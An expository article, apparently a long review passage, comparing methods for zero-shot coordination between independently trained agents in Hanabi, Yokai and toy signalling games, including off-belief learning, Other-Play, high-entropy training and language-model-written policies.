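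Hanabi adds a difficulty because Ann can usually give Ben a hint about his own card. Suppose she can also tell him truthfully whether his card is good, and he plays it for 1 point if it is. When Ben's card is good, a level-1 Ann does much better by telling him than by hinting to Cara, so she mistakenly hints to Cara far less often than when his card is bad. At T = 0.05, a level-2 Ben who sees a hint to Cara therefore believes the chance that his own card is good is about four in a billion. His estimate stays close to zero at later levels.

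When Ann passes up the obvious hint, a level-2 Ben concludes that his card was not worth a hint, while a human in his place concludes that Ann must be relying on him to play it.

### Searching for two moves at once

Hu, Sokota and colleagues designed a search method, IMPROVISED, to find moves like these during play. It starts from a blueprint and considers pairs of actions instead of changing one player's action at a time. In its simplest form, it chooses the pair

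(a₁, a₂) = argmax E_{s₁∼b} max[ q_π(b, s₁, a₁, a₂), q_π(b, s₁) ],

where a₁ must be an action that Alice would never take under the blueprint. The average E covers everything Alice might know. The inner maximum means that for each possibility, Alice uses the new pair only if it is better than the blueprint.

In the game with Ann and Ben, let the blueprint be that Ann never hints and Ben always passes, which is worth 0. If Ann hints and Ben plays, the pair's value is

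0.2 × max(2, 0) + 0.8 × max(−2, 0) = 0.4.

If Ann hints and Ben passes, the value is 0, so the search selects playing as Ben's move after a hint. A level-1 Ben values playing at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2 because he includes the cases in which his card is bad. IMPROVISED excludes those cases on the assumption that Ann would not have hinted in them. A random reference policy removes this assumption about her motives.

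Both players can calculate the best pair of moves separately because it depends only on information they share. Ann then checks whether deviating is worthwhile given what she can see. Ben knows the blueprint never produces her move, so when he sees it, he plays his move from the pair. If the values are exact and there are no ties, the method never lowers the team's expected score.

Ties are a problem because Ben might choose a different response from the one Ann had in mind. The full method has Ann assume that Ben picks among his responses with a softmax, so she avoids deviations that he could easily misread. One version, IMPROVISED-E, looks for the response with the highest expected score, while the other, IMPROVISED-P, looks for the one most likely to be an improvement, however small.

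The researchers used the clone as the blueprint and tested both versions in 200 of the positions where the clone's Cara would complete a finesse. They compared both versions with SPARTA, an earlier search method that changes one player's action at a time and assumes everyone else follows the blueprint. To make the search manageable, they let Ann deviate only by giving Cara a hint, and Ben only by playing a card.

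| Method | Finesses in 200 positions |
|---|---|
| IMPROVISED-P | 62 |
| IMPROVISED-E | 51 |
| SPARTA | 15 |
| Blueprint | 0 |

Searching over pairs produces three to four times as many finesses, but still in less than a third of the positions. In the others, the search may have found no useful deviation or rated a different one higher. Hu, Sokota and colleagues suggest that people may also look for the response most likely to help, since IMPROVISED-P makes more finesses. However, when the researchers used the search only in these positions, IMPROVISED-E scored slightly higher, averaging 18.58 points per game, compared with 18.36 for IMPROVISED-P and 17.52 for the blueprint.

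In 100 full games, IMPROVISED-E made 29 finesses and SPARTA made three. IMPROVISED-E also raised the blueprint's average score from 17.8 to 23.54. Finesses can't explain most of this gain, because they occurred less than once every three games. The search also found many other deviations that are harder for people to interpret. The paper gives no full-game score for SPARTA, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from considering pairs of actions and how much any search would have produced.

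The method is also slow. A single position took about two hours on five processor cores and a GPU, and a full game took 10 to 12 hours on 20 cores and two GPUs. To save time, Ann and Ben shared one calculation of Ben's response in the full games. The researchers had found that separate calculations gave similar results, but these games did not test whether two players could independently agree on a deviation. Ben also has to know the blueprint and interpret deviations the same way Ann does, which a stranger might not do.

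### What Ann and Ben have to know

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) gives a logical analysis of the finesse that separates two things the players need to know. It uses a simplified version without colours, in which Cara has a 2 and Ben may have a 1. Ann's strategy is to tell Cara about her 2 if Ben has a 1, and otherwise to tell Ben that he doesn't have one.

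If Ben knows this strategy, he can conclude from a hint to Cara that he has a 1. If he does not know it, he cannot conclude this, because Ann might be a player who always gives Cara a hint. For the move to be safe, Ann must also know that Ben knows her strategy. Otherwise, as far as she knows, he might not realize that he has a 1 and might let Cara's card fail.

In off-belief learning, Ann does know that Ben will interpret her hint as the choice of a player at the level below. Players at that level do not finesse, so Ben attributes the wrong strategy to her. Ann correctly predicts his mistake, so she has a good reason not to give the hint.

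Bard and colleagues argue that people could work out a finesse without an established convention if each player assumes that the others are trying to communicate something useful. This is consistent with the logical analysis because the assumption rules out the possibility that Ann always gives Cara a hint, which may leave Ben with only one sensible explanation. But a real hand often allows several. Ben might hold the red 1 in a different position, or Ann might have made a mistake. H-Group's rules about which card to play and when reduce this uncertainty.

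### Finesses in 2026

Chirra and colleagues measured how often newer agents finesse in three-player games. They counted the turns on which a colour hint that pointed at exactly one card could start a finesse, then recorded how often the agent gave the hint and how often the next two players completed the move. Each policy played 1,000 deals.

| Agent | Gave the hint | Team completed the finesse |
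|---|---|---|
| IPPO (self-play) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 43.04% | 32.42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the conventions | 57.77% | 43.19% |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra | 58.50% | 44.58% |
| Hybrid using GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.18% | 54.56% |
| Will-Hanabi | 56.50% | 48.00% |

The coding agents completed no finesses until the researchers gave them a written description of the H-Group conventions. They then wrote programs that completed 32% to 43% of the possible finesses. The hybrids, which learn to favour such a program's moves, came close to or exceeded the rate of Will-Hanabi, which follows the same conventions.

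The coding agents might have been able to invent the finesse, even though they failed without the conventions. Their instructions were to prepare for unfamiliar partners and avoid private conventions, and a finesse is risky with a partner who may not recognise it.

By this count, chances for a finesse arise on only 0.18% to 0.39% of turns. The three-player human games described earlier averaged about 58 turns, and a game of that length would have at most one chance in every four or five games. The 2022 test found more than one per game because it used a broader definition. Either way, a team can do very well without the move, since IPPO agents never finesse and still average over 24 points with one another.

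The move matters more when a partner uses it. A human Ann might hint at Cara's unplayable card, expecting Ben to make it playable. If Ben doesn't understand, the team can lose a life. There appears to be no published test of how off-belief learning agents respond in Ben's position, since Ben's move was chosen for him in the 2022 experiment.

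## Where does the method stand against other approaches?

By late 2026, off-belief learning had several competitors. Other-Play trains agents on renamed versions of a game, high-entropy training rewards them for varying their actions, and coding agents write a policy as a program. They all aim to make separately built agents compatible, but they require different things from the designer and remove different causes of disagreement.

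| Approach | What the designer needs | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | A simulator that can start from imagined states, belief models and an agreed reference policy | Meanings that exist only because of the policy being learned | Arbitrary choices between equally good plans, and training errors |
| Other-Play | A list of the game's symmetries | Conventions based on interchangeable labels | Codes that no symmetry connects |
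| High-entropy training | Ordinary games and a large enough reward for randomness | Dependence on where training started | Play too random to coordinate, or conventions that people don't share |
| Coding agents | A capable language model and a written description of the game | Whatever the model judges a stranger would not understand | Different judgments by different models |

### Renaming the parts of the game

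A symmetry is a way of renaming a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is an example. In Other-Play, the program draws a random symmetry for each player at the start of every training game and shows that player the renamed version, so one player's red may be another's blue. The agents maximise

J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ)) ],

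where φⁱ is the symmetry drawn for player i, φⁱ(πⁱ) is that player's policy under the new names, and E averages over the draws.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with two players who simultaneously choose one of three actions. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1 point. Otherwise, they earn 2 if their actions match and lose 2 if they differ. Self-play settles on the first or second action and earns 2, but players from different runs may lose 2. Under Other-Play, the renaming makes the players mismatch half the time, so always choosing the first action earns (2 − 2) / 2 = 0 on average. The third action still earns 1, so Other-Play chooses it. For the same reason, a light code in the cat-and-dog game earns 0 on average under Other-Play, so Alice lifts the barrier for 5 points.

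Other-Play cannot prevent a code if no symmetry turns it into the opposite code. Suppose that in the cat-and-dog game, turning on the light loses 0.1 points and naming a dog correctly earns 10.5 instead of 10. Neither the pets nor the two settings of the light are now interchangeable, so Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. The light earns an average of 10.2 points whether it means "cat" or "dog". Separate runs can settle on either code, and partners from runs with different codes average −10.05. Off-belief learning with a random reference policy still avoids both codes. Bob thinks each pet equally likely when he sees only the light, so he bails out, and Alice lifts the barrier for an average of 5.25.

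Hanabi's colours are interchangeable with one another but not with its ranks. Renaming colours, as Other-Play does, therefore can't stop one team from using colour hints to mean "play this card" while another uses rank hints. This is why Other-Play agents did so badly with Color Bot.

In other games, Other-Play does better than off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues describe a second game with three actions, in which two players earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose the third action, and Other-Play does, because each of the first two is worth only 1.5 on average when their names are randomly swapped.

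Off-belief learning has to put simultaneous moves in order and hide the first from the second player. If π₀ is random, the second player values the first two actions at 3/3 = 1 each and the third at 2/3. At a temperature near zero, it picks one of the first two at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they average 1.5, and further levels don't change the result. Similarly, in the ten-lever game, off-belief learning would choose randomly among the nine 1-point levers and earn 0.11 on average, while Other-Play would choose the tenth and earn 0.9. Off-belief learning determines how players interpret past actions, but in these games they see none and have to choose between equally good plans.

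### Rewarding randomness

High-entropy training doesn't require a list of symmetries or a belief model. Entropy measures how varied a player's choices are:

H = −Σ_a π(a | τⁱ) log π(a | τⁱ).

Entropy is zero if the player always takes the same action and highest if every action is equally likely. The program adds the entropy, multiplied by a weight α that the designer chooses, to the training signal. Many programs already include a small entropy reward to encourage exploration.

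A larger weight prevents small habits from growing into codes. In the matching game, two players score 1 by choosing the same option. Suppose one of them happens to choose left 55% of the time. Left is then worth 0.1 more than right to the other player. If that player chooses with a softmax at temperature 0.1, it goes left 73% of the time, so the habit grows. At temperature 1, it goes left only 52.5% of the time, and the habit keeps shrinking as the players respond to each other.

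Forkel and colleagues show that α acts as this temperature. Training comes to rest only at a policy that satisfies

π(a | τⁱ) ∝ exp(Q_π(a | τⁱ) / α).

High-entropy training defines its policy in the same form as off-belief learning, but Q_π uses beliefs based on the current policy π instead of a fixed π₀. Its beliefs and policy therefore depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing the beliefs, while high-entropy training weakens it until there is only one solution.

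They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold α′ above which exactly one policy satisfies the equation. Training reaches that policy from any starting point, and the policy treats interchangeable labels alike. The proof begins with an extremely large weight, where the only solution is to choose every action equally often. A slightly smaller weight shifts this solution without splitting it in two, and they show that training always ends up near it.

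The theorem assumes a separate parameter for every action at every history, exact calculations and infinitely small training steps. An earlier version also covered training from random samples, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still conjecture that the theorem holds in that case.

The type of entropy reward also matters, because some programs count the variety of later choices as part of an action's value. Forkel and colleagues give an example in which matching on one of two interchangeable actions leads to an extra round with ten pointless options. Counting later variety raises the value of reaching that round, and a higher entropy weight increases the incentive to break the symmetry.

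A policy trained with a large α can be very random, but its most likely action may still be a good one, so after training the researchers make the agent always take that action. In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03. The higher cross-play score is slightly better than that of the researchers' own level-6 off-belief learning agents, which took far longer to train. In some layouts of the cooking game Overcooked, cross-play kept improving up to α = 0.5, while earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

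Some games need more certainty than a high α allows, as in the cat-and-dog game with an 8-point penalty for lifting the barrier. The game with rewards of 3, 3 and 2 has a different problem. When play is almost uniformly random, each of the first two actions is worth about 1 and the third about 0.67. The trained policy therefore treats the first two alike, as the theorem guarantees, but prefers them to the third. Always taking the most likely action then earns 1.5, the same as off-belief learning and less than the 2 available from the third action.

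High-entropy agents still form conventions in Hanabi, but separate runs form the same ones. Those conventions don't suit human-like partners. When Chirra and colleagues paired high-entropy agents with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from human games, the agents scored only 11.64. Ordinary self-play agents scored 13.60, and both implementations of off-belief learning scored higher still.

### A different ranking in Yokai

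Almost all of these comparisons come from Hanabi. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods in a cooperative card game about tracking what everyone knows. In the smaller version, nine cards in three colours lie face down. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the table. The team wins if the cards of each colour end up in a connected group.

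A hint card shows one or more colours, and a player places it on a face-down card to suggest what that card is. The rules allow false hints. Players can end the game before using all the hints. With two players there are four hint cards. In a won game, each hint card still face down at the end is worth 5 points, and each correctly placed hint is worth 1. A team that ends the game immediately and happens to be right therefore earns 20 points, compared with 4 for placing every hint correctly. Ending early with the cards in the wrong places earns nothing or loses points.

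The researchers trained 12 agents with each method. They displayed the colour of every card an agent had already seen, so that memory would not affect the comparison. The average scores with two players were:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy training | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
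| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

High-entropy training ranks first in cross-play in Hanabi and Other-Play ranks last, but in Yokai Other-Play ranks first and off-belief learning last. High-entropy training fails to close the gap between self-play and cross-play, because any entropy weight large enough to close it makes the agents too random to learn the game. With three players, high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first step.

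Ruhdorfer and colleagues give two reasons why Yokai is difficult for off-belief learning. Hints can be false, so the belief model has less reliable evidence than in Hanabi. Each turn also has four steps, so the program has to simulate eight steps before the same player acts again, compared with two in two-player Hanabi. Training therefore takes a lot of computation and memory.

These reasons may explain the low self-play scores, but they don't explain why separate runs disagree. In the exact theory, false hints don't make runs incompatible, because a level-1 player learns nothing from a hint that π₀ placed at random, and all runs should reach the same policy. In practice, cross-play scores are 1.7 points below self-play scores at level 1. Self-play scores rise with each level while cross-play scores show no clear trend, and the researchers leave this for future work.

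In their Other-Play experiments, they used only two kinds of symmetry, swapping colours and rotating the board, because listing every symmetry in Yokai is impractical. Agents scored 4.8 in cross-play both with the two kinds together and with rotations alone. With colour swaps alone they scored 2.1, despite having the highest self-play score at 7.6. The harmful conventions therefore seem to be mostly about space, such as where on the board to gather the cards.

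Off-belief learning agents may have the same problem. If gathering cards on the left is as good as gathering them on the right, small errors in the learned values can lead agents to choose different sides in different runs, whatever they believe about the past. Training off-belief learning agents on rotated boards would test this, but there appears to be no published result. Even the Other-Play list is probably incomplete, since it leaves out mirror images of the board.

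### Policies written as programs

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues instead had a language model write a policy as a program. They gave the model a description of the game, a policy template and standard tools for editing files and running code. For up to two hours, the model wrote the program, ran it in games with copies of itself, recorded what it had learned and revised the code. It had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished program played without further help from the model.

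The researchers asked each model for a policy that would score well with independently written partners and avoid private conventions. The model could not measure this directly, because it never saw another run's program. It had to judge which version would work best with such partners, even if another version scored higher in self-play. The researchers ran each model six times with differently worded instructions.

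In the Yokai setting where Other-Play scored 4.8, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both. When agents had to remember the cards themselves, the two models' programs scored 6.5 and 6.9 respectively in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 0. Five people who played 25 games under that rule averaged 5.7, but the group is too small for a firm comparison. Both models' programs also scored 8.0 in the full game with 16 cards, which ordinary self-play had failed to learn.

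Testing and revision accounted for part of this success. When GPT-6 Astra had to write its Yokai program in a single answer, it scored 5.7 in cross-play, which still beats every trained method. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.7 even with revisions, so the approach depends on a very capable model.

In two-player Hanabi, the programs score lower with one another but higher with some human-like partners. The table gives average scores, including those with the AH2AC2 bots and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-Group conventions.

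| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
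| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Without written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about the same as off-belief learning with the AH2AC2 bots and almost ten points higher with Will-Hanabi. Giving it a description of the conventions adds another five points with Will-Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the programs score lower in cross-play because it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long game.

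Their hybrid networks address this. Training minimises

L = L_SP + λ L_CE,

where L_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, L_CE is high when the network gives the program's chosen moves a low probability, and λ is 0.2. The network learns from billions of steps of self-play, while the program steers it towards one set of conventions. The hybrid beats off-belief learning with both kinds of bot. Its two-point lead with the AH2AC2 bots may be an overestimate, since off-belief learning scored 21.04 in the benchmark's original tests.

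The coding agents already have some knowledge of the H-Group conventions. When the researchers asked four language models about these conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points, though only 42% to 75% when they had to apply the conventions to example positions. Agents that aren't given the written conventions therefore still know some of them, so we can't tell from that condition how much of a score comes from reasoning about strangers. Results from the cooking game Overcooked V2 suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts in that benchmark, but its programs had higher cross-play scores than the earlier methods in all six.

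Some of those layouts require partners to develop a signal during play, using the outcome of each order to work out what the signal means. In one, Other-Play scored −11 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 218. Nobody has tested off-belief learning there, but with a random reference policy it would discard such signals, as it would in the ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game.

### Language models in the cat-and-dog game

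Language models can also choose each move directly, but they coordinated poorly this way in an earlier study. Hayler and colleagues described the cat-and-dog game to a range of models, told them they would play with independent partners and asked them to aim for a high score with those partners. Many models still used the light instead of lifting the barrier for a safe 5 points, and they disagreed about what the light meant.

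To find each model's usual choice, the researchers asked it the same question 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever pet they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, lifted the barrier when playing Alice, and bailed out when playing Bob if they saw only a light. Greater capability did not reliably help in later models either, as GPT-5.6 Sol lifted the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

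The models often explained their choice by calling one meaning of the light natural. If a model had a stable idea of what was natural, it should at least have coordinated with itself. The researchers tested this by telling each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then lifted the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both pets. Translating the game into German or renaming the signals also changed some models' choices, although the rewards stayed the same.

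Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles for working with unfamiliar partners. With such a text in their prompts, the models consistently took the safe 5 points. The text applies to more than one game, so it plays the same role as the shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination. A program can also search for good principles, and some it found worked better than those the researchers wrote by hand.

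Using shared principles takes much less compute than training a hierarchy of policies and belief models, but it works only if every model interprets the text in a compatible way. The coding agents' instruction to avoid private conventions is a simple example. Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger models and repeated testing. They did not include the cat-and-dog game, so it is unclear whether their agents would have lifted the barrier.

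### What cross-play between runs measures

High-entropy training has one of the best cross-play scores in Hanabi and one of the worst scores with bots that learned from people. Cross-play between runs measures whether a method produces the same conventions each time, even if nobody else uses those conventions.

Zero-shot coordination aims only to let designers who agree on a method build compatible agents. Even for this purpose, testing agents from different runs of one program is a substitute for testing agents from separately written programs. Wolski and colleagues checked this substitute with variants of Other-Play in Yokai and found that it worked well. The 95% confidence intervals for the average score were 4.61 to 5.17 for agents paired within a variant and 4.75 to 4.94 for agents paired across variants, so a small difference remains possible.

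The variants differed in details such as the type of memory network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, but all came from the same researchers and used the same definition of Other-Play. They therefore don't show what would happen if two teams interpreted the same paper differently, for example by listing different symmetries. The Yokai results for colours and rotations suggest that such differences could matter a great deal.

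Off-belief learning leaves more to interpretation. Its two existing implementations score almost five points apart when paired with the AH2AC2 bots, which suggests that they may use different conventions. Pairing agents from both implementations at the same level would test this directly without any new training.

Forkel and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind on high-entropy training. They paired Hanabi agents trained with different entropy weights and found them almost perfectly compatible when the weights were high and close together. Networks without memory needed much higher weights than networks with memory. Two designers who agreed only to use "high entropy" could therefore still build agents that fail when paired.

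The usual calculation also makes cross-play scores look more certain than they are. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, but each run appears in 11 of them, so one unusual run affects many results. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pair when estimating the error, and Wolski and colleagues did so. In one of their variants, three of the eight runs were much weaker than the rest. A smaller experiment could easily have missed or exaggerated this difference.

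### What off-belief learning still offers

Off-belief learning no longer has the highest cross-play score in either game, and it takes more compute to train than high-entropy self-play. But it lets the designer control how much an agent reads into its partner's actions by choosing the level. The entropy weight in self-play can make separate runs agree, but it doesn't determine how many steps of inference their shared conventions involve. The number of steps matters when a partner gives literal hints, because a level-1 Hanabi agent does better with a copy of itself than with a level-5 agent that reads those hints as instructions.

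Level 1 also provides a baseline that is nearly free of conventions. In two-player Hanabi, it scores 20.85 in cross-play, compared with 24.45 for high-entropy agents. Conventions therefore seem to be worth roughly 3.6 points, although some of the difference may come from better training. In a small game, a designer can calculate the baseline exactly. For example, the designer can judge a language model that uses the light against the 5 points for lifting the barrier.

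In larger games, the quality of the baseline depends on how well the agents are trained. In Yokai, level-1 agents score 4.0 with their own training partners and 2.3 with others, so they must still rely on something that differs between training runs.
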